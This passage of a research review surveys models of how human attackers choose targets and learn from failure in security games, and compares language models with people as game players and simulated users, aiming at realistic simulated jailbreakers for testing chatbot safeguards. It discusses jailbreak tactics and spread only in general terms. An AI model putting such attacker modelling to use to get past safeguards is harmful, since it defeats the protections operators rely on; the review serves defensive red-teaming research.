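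The experiment involved one network and one model, and nobody was attacking a chatbot. But the same change could affect data on jailbreaks, because researchers can't tell from a log of prompts whether a person or a model wrote them. In a competition with thousands of chats, some of the entrants may have had help from a model.

The human behaviour that a simulated attacker has to match is therefore changing. Data from people who worked without AI assistants in 2023 may describe few of today's attackers, who may make more attempts, follow more similar paths and pay less attention to boundaries. A close match with AI-assisted attackers could also be misleading. If the simulator runs on the same model as their assistants, both may use the same way in because that model tends to select it, even if the simulator reproduces none of the human decisions about when to redirect the attack or stop.

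## Models of human adversaries from repeated security games

Researchers in physical security have fitted equations to how people choose what to attack and how their choices change after a success or a failure. Volunteers play poachers, thieves or hackers in simple online games. These games leave out much of what makes jailbreaking difficult, but they record every attempt and its result. The equations give numerical predictions, so researchers can test each one against people's choices as a candidate for the attacker's rule π(a | h, g).

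### Guards and targets

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with fewer guards than targets moves first by committing to a random pattern of protection. For example, she might guard one airport terminal on 40% of days and another on 20%. The attacker then picks one target, knowing these percentages, perhaps from watching the guards, but not where the guards will be that day. Software based on such games has helped schedule security at Los Angeles International Airport and on US flights.

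If x is the chance that a guard is at a target, R the attacker's reward when there is no guard and P the (negative) penalty when there is one, the attacker's expected utility is

U = (1 − x)R + xP

The example below has three targets and one guard.

| Target | Chance of a guard | Reward | Penalty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| B | 20% | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 4 | −6 | 0 |

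A perfectly rational attacker would choose A every time. The first deployed systems assumed such attackers, according to *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013). People are much less predictable, so a defence that assumes perfect rationality can rely on choices they don't make.

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) tested a defence that mixed true warnings with bluffs. Players tried to steal data from one of six computers over four rounds of 25 trials. After a player picked a computer, a message sometimes warned that a security analyst was monitoring it, and the player could continue or withdraw. On one computer, for instance, a player who continued gained 9 points if it was unmonitored and lost 9 if it was monitored. An analyst monitored it 42% of the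 time. The defence always warned the player when an analyst was monitoring, and it bluffed another 42% of the time. A warning was therefore true half the time, so continuing after one earned 0 points on average, the same as withdrawing.

The theory assumes that a rational attacker faced with such a tie will withdraw. Warnings made people attack less, but the defence was less effective than the theory predicted.

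### Choosing with errors

The quantal response model assumes that people usually choose better options but make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The chance of choosing target i is

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

where the sum runs over all the targets. With λ = 1 and utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The attacker therefore chooses A about 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%.

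The parameter λ measures how closely the attacker's choices follow the utilities. When λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the choices approach perfect rationality.

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.77 | 60% | 28% | 13% |
| 0.91 | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) fitted the value 0.77 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 0.91 to 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. The intelligence experts were slightly more rational than the workers. A defence designed for a perfectly rational attacker did worse against the experts than one based on a fitted model in all 22 games tested, and significantly worse in 19.

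A value of λ has meaning only for a given scale of payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. Researchers therefore can't apply a value from one game to another without checking the payoff units.

### Fitting the weights to human play

Quantal response keeps the textbook formula for expected utility and adds noise to the choice. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that people use a cruder rule, and replaced the formula with a weighted sum of what the players saw on the screen:

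U = w₁x + w₂R + w₃P

They called the result subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. To fit it, they looked for the weights that made the players' actual choices most probable. If Nᵢ people attacked target i, these weights maximise

log L = Σᵢ Nᵢ log qᵢ

This function has a single peak, so a computer can find the best weights reliably. Choices by 33 people in ten games gave w₁ = −9.85, w₂ = 0.37 and w₃ = 0.15. For the three targets in the example, these weights predict that 31% of people will choose A, 58% B and 11% C. Target B becomes the favourite because it has the fewest guards, although A has a higher average payoff.

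Players in these games had to open one of eight gates, three of which had guards behind them. Nguyen and colleagues compared predicted with actual choices in 100 games that they had not used for fitting. SUQR's predictions showed no statistically significant difference from the actual choices in 51% of games, compared with only 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's own reward and penalty to SUQR's sum reduced its figure to 44%. SUQR did best, but people still departed detectably from its predictions in about half the games.

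The weights also varied with the players and the game. The last column below shows how much extra reward would offset a guard being present 10 percentage points more often.

| Players and game | w₁ (guards) | w₂ (reward) | w₃ (penalty) | Extra reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.7 points |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 2.0 points |
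| Online workers, 24 targets | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.9 points |

Refitting SUQR's weights improved the defence. In the 24-target games, Nguyen and colleagues compared SUQR with a cautious method that doesn't model the attacker in detail. With the old weights, SUQR did significantly better in 8 of 22 games and significantly worse in 3. With the new weights, it did better in 11 and worse in 1. A simulator tuned on one group of people and one kind of target is likely to need refitting before anyone uses it elsewhere.

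### Learning from success and failure

Suppose an attacker chooses target A and is caught by the guard. Quantal response and SUQR still predict the same choices as before, because neither model includes the result of the attack. Refitting them doesn't help much, since the data used for fitting show only that someone chose A. If anything, the new weights would make the models predict more attacks on A.

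*A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) tested how much players' results affect their later choices. Mechanical Turk workers played poachers who each placed a snare in one of 25 cells of a wildlife park, while nine rangers each protected a cell. For each cell, players could see the penalty, the chance that a ranger was there and the reward, which was the number of animals minus a deduction for distance. They played five rounds, one every few days, and the patrol pattern could change between rounds. About 38 people completed all five rounds in each version.

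After a success, 75.2% of players attacked a similar target in the next round, compared with 52.45% after a failure. Similarity refers to features such as animals, penalty, distance and risk, so a player could move to a different cell and still count as repeating the choice.

The difference of about 23 percentage points may overstate how much players' results affected their next choices. Cautious players who always chose cells with few rangers would succeed more often and also keep choosing similar cells, even if they ignored their results. Comparing people who took the same risk but got different results would separate the effect of results from the effect of caution.

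Kar and colleagues built these reactions into a model called SHARP. For each kind of target, they count the round's successes s and failures f and calculate a "vulnerability" between −1 and 1:

v = (s − f) / (s + f)

Its average over the rounds so far, v̄, is the target's "attractiveness", which changes the subjective utility:

U′ = (1 − cv̄)w₁f(x) + (1 + cv̄)w₂φ + (1 + cv̄)w₃P + (1 − cv̄)w₄D

Here φ is the number of animals, D is the distance to the cell, and f(x) is the perceived chance of a ranger. The factor c equals 1/(N − r) after round r of N. It starts small because early rounds provide little information about how people respond to different levels of protection. The fitted weights make the second and third terms positive and the other two negative. Failures therefore shrink the positive terms and enlarge the negative ones, and successes do the opposite.

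Suppose again that A, B and C start with subjective utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and that A's utility consists of positive terms worth 3 and negative terms worth −1. In the first of five rounds, the only attack on A fails, so v̄ is −1 and c is 0.25. The positive terms shrink by a quarter to 2.25 and the negative terms grow by a quarter to −1.25, so A's utility falls from 2 to 1.

Attacks on B succeeded and failed equally often, so its utility stays at 1. Nobody tried C. For untried targets, SHARP takes a weighted average of the results at up to five of the most similar targets, with weights of 1 over the squared distance between their features. If C is at distance 1 from A and distance 2 from B, its estimated vulnerability is

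(1 × (−1) + ¼ × 0) / (1 + ¼) = −0.8

If C's terms are worth 2 and −2, its utility falls from 0 to −0.8 even though no one has attacked it. The predicted choices change from 67%, 24% and 9% to 46%, 46% and 8%.

Kar and colleagues judged the models by how well patrols based on each one protected the animals. They gave SUQR and two of its variants the same f(x), because the original version had wrongly implied that rangers attracted poachers. In the second round, all three still did worse than a simple patrol plan designed for the worst case. In one park layout, the defender's average score was −5.26 with SUQR, −0.18 with the worst-case plan and −0.10 with SHARP. SHARP outperformed every other model throughout. The variant that had been the basis of PAWS, a real anti-poaching system, did worst in both layouts where it was tested.

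SHARP combined several new features, so its success doesn't come from the learning rule alone. But a version with c fixed at 1, which trusted early data fully, still beat SUQR in the one layout where it was tested. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), an extended version of the study, added an experiment with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia, and SHARP performed better there too. The paper also tested a standard reinforcement-learning model, which learns from feedback but did poorly compared with SHARP. So an attacker that learns from failure may still not learn the way people do.

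The fitted f(x) showed that the poachers underestimated small probabilities and overestimated large ones. Prospect theory, a well-known account of decisions under risk, predicts the opposite. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also reports a conflict with prospect theory in a game about urban crime, so giving a simulated attacker textbook biases could make it less like real players.

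### Memories that fade

Instance-based learning comes from cognitive psychology. It assumes that people choose by recalling what happened in similar situations, and that recent and frequent events are easier to recall. Chen, Chirra and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*, set out the equations. Leaving out similarity and random noise, the activation of memory i at time t is

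Sᵢ = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−d)

where the sum runs over the times t′ at which that result occurred, and d is the rate of decay. The chance of recalling the memory, among all those about the same option, is

pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ/τ)

A higher τ makes recall more random. The value of the option blends the remembered payoffs uᵢ:

V = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ

The model then picks the option with the highest V.

In the worked example, the attacker now has to estimate the utilities from memory. Suppose he has earned 2 points at A on trials 1 and 2, 1 point at B on trial 3 and nothing at C on trial 4. The values are again 2, 1 and 0, so he returns to A on trial 5, where he meets a guard and gets nothing. With τ = 1 and d = 1, the two successes at A have a combined strength of 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45, while the failure, one trial old, has a strength of 1. He recalls a success with probability 0.45/1.45, or 31%, so A's value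 falls to 0.62, below B's value of 1, and he switches to B.

As the failure becomes less recent, the two successes regain their influence. If B keeps yielding 1 point, how soon he goes back depends on the decay rate.

| Decay rate d | Value of A on trial 6 | Choice on trial 6 | Returns to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | A | Never leaves |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | B | Trial 7 |
| 1 | 0.62 | B | Trial 9 |

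In this example, an attacker who forgets faster stays away from A longer, because the failure is his most recent memory. The models therefore predict different behavior after a single failed attack on A.

| Model | A | B | C | What happens to the failure over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | 67% | 24% | 9% | It never had an effect |
| SHARP | 46% | 46% | 8% | It counts equally with later rounds in the average |
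| Instance-based learning (d = 1) | 0% | 100% | 0% | It fades, and the attacker returns |

The last model's choices are certain because it leaves out noise, which would spread them. Even so, a researcher could distinguish the models by measuring how long people wait before retrying something that failed.

### Testing the models on people

Abbasi, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2016) compared the two kinds of model directly in *Adversaries Wising Up*. In their game, players robbed six metro stations while two police officers patrolled. The researchers excluded 24 of the 215 people recruited and analysed each remaining player's first 50 attacks.

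Players fell into three groups based on how often they moved to a different station between attacks, a measure much like a rate of strategy switches. Some moved at most 10% of the time, some moved at least 70% of the time, and the rest fell in between. Players who moved less tended to choose better stations. Over the 50 attacks, more players settled into the group that rarely moved, and the fitted λ rose.

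The table shows the models' errors in predicting the share of moves from each station to every other station, for people whose data the researchers had held back. The researchers refitted the updated versions of quantal response and SUQR after every ten attacks.

| Model | All players | Rarely moved | Sometimes moved | Often moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
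| SUQR | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Quantal response, updated | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| SUQR, updated | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Instance-based learning | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Across all players, the models performed almost equally well, but instance-based learning, which tied for the lowest overall error, did far worse than the others on people who rarely moved. All the errors are also large relative to the average share per station, which is only 0.17 with six stations. The updated models' advantage within groups may come more from fresh data than from a better account of learning, because they were adjusted to players' latest choices during the game.

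Instance-based learning has done better in other studies. Cranford and colleagues report that it accurately reproduced people's attack decisions in the game with the warnings, and that something like confirmation bias emerged from the way it retrieved memories. One memory process might therefore produce several of the patterns that sensors scored as separate biases in the hacking exercises. In a game with decoy computers, *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior in an Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* found that instance-based learning and a modified form of Thompson sampling came closest to people's behaviour over time. So an algorithm related to the two-tactic bandit described earlier can resemble human learning, at least after modification.

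Chen and colleagues trained two neural networks, one of them a fine-tuned language model, to predict from an individual player's past results whether that player would continue an attack or withdraw. They used 107,900 decisions from the game with the warnings. Both networks matched people's decisions better than instance-based learning did, but they were generally worse at predicting mistakes than correct decisions.

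These models made each prediction from the player's real history. A simulated attacker has to build on its own earlier choices, so small errors could accumulate until its behavior no longer resembles any real player's. A realistic simulation therefore needs more than accurate next-step predictions.

A more demanding test is to change the defence and see whether people react as predicted. *Adaptive Cyber Deception* used an instance-based model to design warnings that adapted to each attacker. The model predicted that more people would heed these warnings, and new experiments with human participants confirmed the prediction. A developer would want the same kind of evidence before trusting a simulator to forecast the effects of a patch.

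### Poachers in the field

Poaching offers a test outside the laboratory. Poachers strike repeatedly, often with little surveillance beforehand. De Nittis and Trovò (2018) point out in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* that poaching attacks leave far more data than attacks on airports.

*Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) uses records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda to compare SUQR with a much more flexible model, which assumes only that a small change in protection can't cause an abrupt change in attacks. The flexible model predicted poaching better than SUQR and the other existing methods, but it needs more data. The result suggests that SUQR's simple weighted sum, which had done well with online workers, misses part of how real poachers choose.

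The same paper explains why a model can predict attacks well and still lead to a poor defence. If rangers have patrolled in much the same way for years, their records contain little beyond poachers' responses to that pattern, but the best new patrol may be one that no poacher in the data has faced. Sinha and colleagues therefore want records of responses to many different patrols, not just many attacks. A company that has run one version of its safeguards for months has the same problem, even if it has logged a large number of attacks.

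### Learned biases and the decision to attack

The models so far require researchers to choose a form for the attacker's behaviour in advance. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) tried to avoid this in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*. They trained a neural network on records of past play to estimate how well a given defence would do, without giving it the attacker's preferences or biases. They tested the method on 90 games about inspecting network traffic, with 5,000 examples for each game.

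The examples came from programs rather than people. Each program followed quantal response, prospect theory or a rule that flattens differences between probabilities. The network could learn these three biases, which researchers had already written as formulas, but the study doesn't show whether it could learn a real person's biases. Collecting 5,000 examples per game from volunteers would also be expensive.

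Turner, Guidetti and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception*, address a decision that most security games skip, which is whether to attack at all. In their model, an attacker looking at a possible decoy computer engages if this score is high enough:

(B − S) − R(E − D)

B is the belief that the target is worthwhile, S is scepticism, E is experience with decoys and D is how convincing the decoy is. R, the amount of reconnaissance, determines how much E and D matter.

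The formula is still a hypothesis about what makes attackers hesitate. Simulations with it matched trends in published hacking exercises, but Turner and colleagues had inferred the inputs from those same exercises, so a match was likely from the start. They had not yet tested the formula on new participants. The inputs are also inconsistent. For one group of participants, the values in a table give a score of 0.19, while those in the text give 0.55. The paper limits R to between 0 and 1 but uses values from 1.1 to 1.7.

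### From targets to jailbreaks

A researcher could apply these models to jailbreaking by treating each tactic as a target and the safeguard's chance of stopping it as the chance that the target is guarded. Some findings seem likely to carry over, such as the tendency to repeat successes and the large differences in how readily people switch. The fitted weights are less likely to carry over, since they changed even between games with eight targets and games with 24.

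Jailbreakers also have to infer the chance of a refusal from experience, whereas poachers in Kar and colleagues' game knew the chance of a ranger in every cell. This difference favours instance-based learning, which can work from remembered results alone.

Choosing the list of options is a harder problem, because quantal response divides 100% among a fixed set of targets and its predictions depend on how researchers count them. Suppose A, B and C are tactics and A is role-play. If a researcher splits role-play into two labels, each with a utility of 2, the predicted share of role-play attempts rises from 67% to 80%, even though the attackers' behavior hasn't changed. Unlike airport terminals, tactics have no natural boundaries, and different studies of jailbreaks have used different lists.

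Jailbreakers can also add new options to the list. SHARP and instance-based learning can estimate the value of an untried option from its similarity to familiar ones, including when the options are text. Chen and colleagues also modelled people judging phishing emails, and measured how similar the emails were by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. The same method could score a new jailbreak prompt, but none of these models could write one. A designer could have a language model write the prompts and use a fitted rule to decide when to switch tactics, so that at least the switching would be based on human data.

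The experiments provide little evidence about quitting, because players were encouraged to continue in ways that a hobbyist whose jailbreak has stopped working is not. Kar and colleagues sent repeated reminders and paid a $2.50 bonus for finishing all five rounds, which kept about 84% of players from the second round to the last.

The games also lack copying, because players had no way to share what they learned. SHARP still pools everyone's successes and failures, so one player's failure lowers a target's predicted appeal for all of them. This assumption is strange for people who never spoke to one another, though it might suit members of a busy jailbreak forum. Even there, it would overstate how fast news spreads, given how long the "Anarchy" prompts took to get from Discord to Reddit.

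## Language models compared with people in repeated games and conversations

Researchers have also had language models play games like these under the same rules as people, and have compared models with people in conversations with an AI. None of the experiments involves attacking a chatbot's safeguards, though the games are contests in which a player tries to outguess an opponent and learns from each result. The conversations are mostly cooperative, but their form is closer to jailbreaking because a person types a message, reads the reply and decides what to write next.

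### Outguessing a predictable opponent

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, studied rock-paper-scissors in games of 300 rounds. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The opponents were 15 bots with habits that a player could exploit. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the player's last one. Others used patterns in the player's moves to predict and counter the next one.

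The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. The researchers gave four language models instructions based on those given to the people. Each model played 20 games against every bot, making 90,000 choices in total.

Random play wins a third of the rounds on average, so a player can do better only by working out the bot's habit. Both people and models did this against the simpler fixed-rule bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people overall, largely because they found the habits sooner. By the end of the games, people were winning about as often as these models. But people stayed near chance throughout against two of the more complex bots, while the three models did better. No player could exploit the most complex bot.

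To find out how the players differed, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs to improve their scores. Each program uses the last round's moves and points to calculate the probability of each possible next move. Programs scored well if they were simple and predicted the players' choices accurately. For each kind of player, the researchers then picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

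The programs for people and for the three stronger models all record what each move has earned after each combination of previous moves, but they differ in what they record about the opponent.

| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| People | How often it plays each move | 3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often it plays each move after each previous move | 9 |
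| GPT-5.1 | How often it plays each move, given more of the history | 27 |

Suppose a bot nearly always plays paper after rock, scissors after paper, and rock after scissors. Over a long game it plays each move about a third of the time, so the three-entry record doesn't help predict its next move. The nine-entry record shows that paper follows rock about 90% of the time, so after the bot plays rock, the player should answer with scissors. People can also beat a bot like this, but it takes them longer. Presumably their record of what each move has earned eventually leads them to the same answer.

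A program that learns faster than people is useful to a developer looking for the worst an attacker could do, but its extra speed makes it less accurate for forecasting what people will do. For example, a filter's refusals might follow a pattern that most hobbyists never work out. If a simulator built on GPT-5.1 worked it out in an afternoon, the developer might replace a filter that could have held against hobbyists for months. With a simpler pattern, the simulator might correctly predict that hobbyists will get through but greatly underestimate how long they will take.

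A weaker model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for people. GPT OSS 120B did about as badly as people against the two complex bots, and its program records equally little about the opponent. But its win rate fell as the games went on, while people's rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make good use of a long history. They also cite 2024 work by Fan and colleagues in which GPT-4 did worse than people in a ten-round version of the game. Some model between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 might have matched the human win rate only because its skill happened to be at that level.

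The programs are hypotheses that predict well but may not describe how people or models actually decide. They also describe the average person, so they could miss a minority of experts who track opponents closely. But the basic difference between people and models doesn't depend on how the programs are interpreted, because the human program predicted each model's moves significantly worse than that model's own program did, and the models' programs predicted people's moves worse than the human program did.

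### Reactions to winning and losing

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, looked more directly at what players do after a failure. They classified each move as a stay (a repeat), an upgrade (the move that would beat the player's last one) or a downgrade (the move that would lose to it). They tested whether this choice depended on the result of the previous round, and found that it did for 36 of 90 people (40%) and for 63 of 126 runs by six language models (50%). The difference could be due to chance.

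The similarity disappeared when people and models faced two simple bots. The table gives the player's wins minus the bot's wins, on average.

| Bot's habit | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stays after a win, upgrades after a loss | +2.01 | +4.50 |
| Downgrades after a win, stays after a loss | +6.42 | −6.44 |

People did well against the second bot, but only one of the six models, Claude 3.7, came out ahead. DeepSeek-R1 did especially badly, and without it the models' average would have been −3.67 rather than −6.44. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models use the same shortcuts as people but apply them more rigidly and adapt less when the opponent changes.

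Models tested in 2025 lost to a predictable bot that people could beat, but models tested in 2026 beat bots that people could not. Because the bots were different, the two studies don't measure progress on a single scale. Still, a developer who had corrected a simulator for adapting too slowly might have needed to slow its adaptation a year later.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the game most like evading a safeguard. In this "inspection game", the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk. The employer, a program that adapts to the player's choices, chooses whether to inspect. The researchers compared 67 people, who believed they were facing another person, with seven groups of about 50 model runs each over 150 rounds.

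GPT-5 earned about as much as people. GPT-4.1 earned far less, except when its prompt told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. That instruction raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about as much as people earned. A change in the prompt can determine whether a simulator looks human, as with the red-teaming instructions that Feffer and colleagues varied.

Sohail and colleagues also measured how often players switched between working and shirking. This rate varied more among people than among runs of any one model. A developer who ran GPT-5 many times to represent many employees might therefore get the average earnings right but miss the people who rarely switch and those who switch constantly. In a separate rock-paper-scissors experiment with 184 people, GPT-5 was also better than people at adjusting to opponents that reasoned further ahead.

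People's behaviour can also drift over repeated rounds in ways that models' behaviour does not. In a public goods game, players decide each round how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that people's contributions fell over time, while language models' contributions stayed flat or rose, whatever the model's size. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists 15 studies that compare models with people in strategic games, and each study measured at least one difference. In one of them, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and people 37%.

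### A program that fails where people fail

A more encouraging result comes from Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*. They used 218 participants and seven bots from the same human experiment as Wang and colleagues, but placed the language model inside a larger program called Hypothetical Minds. The model, GPT-4o, writes guesses about the opponent's rule, such as "opponent counters my previous move", and uses each guess to predict the next move. The program then updates the value V of each guess:

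V ← V + 0.3(r − V)

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The program relies on a guess while V is above 0.7 and otherwise asks for new ones. Even a guess with the highest possible value, 1, drops to 0.4 after one wrong prediction. So any failure sends the program looking for another explanation, however well the old one had worked.

People won 58% to 67% of rounds against the four simplest bots, about 40% against two harder ones and 34% against the hardest, which is no better than chance. Hypothetical Minds showed a similar pattern against six of the seven bots, but it won more often than people did against three of the simple ones, taking 74% to 77% of rounds. Its learning curves correlated with people's at 0.38. When GPT-4o chose its moves directly, without the surrounding program, it beat chance against only one bot.

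The exception was a bot that copied the player's last move. People easily learned to beat it, but Hypothetical Minds did worse than chance because GPT-4o often mistook the copying for a different rule. With Llama 3 in place of GPT-4o, the program beat the copying bot but did worse against several others. A designer can therefore build a program around a language model that makes it learn more like people do, but needs to test the program again whenever the model changes.

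Cross and colleagues also tested why the program failed by giving it a description of each bot's rule. It then won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots, so its main difficulty was thinking of the right rule. If people who attack chatbots have the same difficulty, an automated attacker that starts with a library of thousands of tactics skips the step that people find hardest.

### Simulated customers and real people

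The most detailed comparison of conversations is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model usually plays the customer, who might want to change a flight or return a purchase. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer instead, and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.2 throughout.

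They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on six aspects, including communication style, how it shared information and how it reacted when things went wrong. For a behaviour with an average rate M in the simulator and H in people, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

If a simulator changes its approach in 19.1% of its messages and people do so in 8.4%, it scores 61 on that measure. The formula compares averages, so a simulator whose customers all behaved alike could still score 100 on many of the measures. Comparing three separate groups of people with one another gave an overall score of 92.7, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

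| Measure | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifying details per message, such as order numbers | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that suggest a change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o), 16.5% (CoSER-8B) |
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |

Simulators also complained less. In one conversation, the agent found the wrong flight reservation, and the person kept telling it so in a few blunt words. On the same task, GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised, asked for help and suggested something else the agent could do. Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

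The figures for changes of approach don't directly measure strategy switching, because the researchers counted words and phrases such as "instead" and "let's try" in all of a customer's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. A customer who wanted a blue lamp instead of a red one could count as changing approach. The direction of the difference between simulators and people also varies. In a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini changed approach in 8% of its messages and people in 12%. Two simulators, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, scored about 88 for their reactions overall, not far below the human groups' 93.5.

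Telling a model to behave like a person didn't reliably make it do so. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed frustration even less often than it had without these instructions. Its changes of approach fell from 8% to 6%, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The study gives little evidence about when people give up. The participants were playing a role for pay and had no real flight to change. GPT-5 also screened their conversations for quality, partly on whether they had made a reasonable effort, and the researchers dropped the ones that failed, which would have removed some of the people who lost patience. The simulators had no real option to leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated customer in τ-bench cannot decline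 its goal, so its willingness to continue is part of the set-up. The paper also describes a Google study of shopping conversations in which a simulator had instructions to quit if it became too annoyed. Its behaviour still differed measurably from people's.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) studies people who were pursuing their own aims. It cuts off real WildChat conversations after a chatbot reply and compares each user's actual next message with a simulated one. The main test is whether users push back more when the chatbot challenges their stated position than when it endorses it. The primary GPT simulator changed its behaviour much less than real users did, and tended to restate its request instead. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users. Limiting what the primary simulator was supposed to know made it respond more to being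 challenged, but giving it examples from real users didn't help.

This is relevant to jailbreaking because a user who is refused can also either argue or reword the request. If the primary GPT simulator responded to refusals as it did to disagreement, it would produce too many reworded requests and too few arguments. But the study is about disagreement, and people may react differently to a chatbot that won't answer.

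### Simulated people who are too careful

People who attack chatbots also make decisions about their own security, such as whether to use their main account or to worry about a ban. No one seems to have tested simulations of these decisions. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, however, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce ordinary users' security and privacy choices. They turned 15 published human studies into 30 tests and ran 12 models on them with four kinds of persona. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100.

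In one of the original studies, people revealed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over which of their answers would be published. This is called the control paradox, because the sense of control made people less careful. With some combinations of model and persona, simulated people who had more control revealed less.

Other simulations were too consistently careful. The researchers asked 759 simulated people whether they shredded or burned personal documents before throwing them away. When the personas described general attitudes to privacy, 461 gave the highest score on a five-point scale, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. When the personas were tailored to the topic of the test, 754 gave the highest score and one mentioned a practical obstacle.

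The scores for behaviour are less impressive than they look. In these 11 tests, r is the ratio between how often the simulated people did something under one condition and how often they did it under the other. The score is

50r if r is between 0 and 1, or 50 + 50 (ln r / ln 100) if r is between 1 and 100

A simulation in which people ignored the difference between the conditions would have r = 1 and score 50. The average score for behaviour was 56. The formula also has no target value for r, so a simulation that exaggerates an effect scores higher than one that gets its size right.

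More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average score, 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61. Li and colleagues suggest that strong models may give idealised answers where people rely on habit and guesswork. Prompts that encouraged models to weigh convenience against risk, as people often do, raised the four tested models' average score by 2.55 points.

Li and colleagues warn against assuming that such agents behave realistically in adversarial testing. A simulated attacker that was similarly overcautious might open new accounts and space out its requests while many real hobbyists were still using their everyday accounts. The developer would then overestimate how hard hobbyists are to detect. But the tests contain no attackers, and each behavioural scenario has only one step, so they can't show how anyone learns from being caught.

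### Training more human simulators

Most of the simulators so far were general-purpose assistants told to play a person. Developers train assistants to be helpful and clear, which may be why the customers they simulate are so patient. Another approach is to train a model to write what the user would write.

In Zhou and colleagues' study, UserLM-8B, a model trained in this way on human conversations, scored 62.0 overall, lower than many ordinary assistants. It scored 80.0 for its reactions when things went wrong, compared with 72.4 for GPT-4o, but only 50.8 for how it shared information. It sometimes confused its role and introduced itself as the customer service agent.

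*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports progress with a successor, UserLM-2.0. Assistants told to act as users usually cover everything in their assigned task but sound unnatural, while most models trained as users sound natural but miss parts of the task. UserLM-2.0 did best overall and produced 100 valid conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol. Real conversations still beat it by 28.2% on naturalness and 8.0% on task coverage.

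Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained a small model called DITTO with written criticism as well as scores. DITTO makes an attempt, a judge model explains what was wrong with it, and DITTO tries again with the criticism in view. Training rewards the better attempts, so DITTO learns to improve without needing criticism later.

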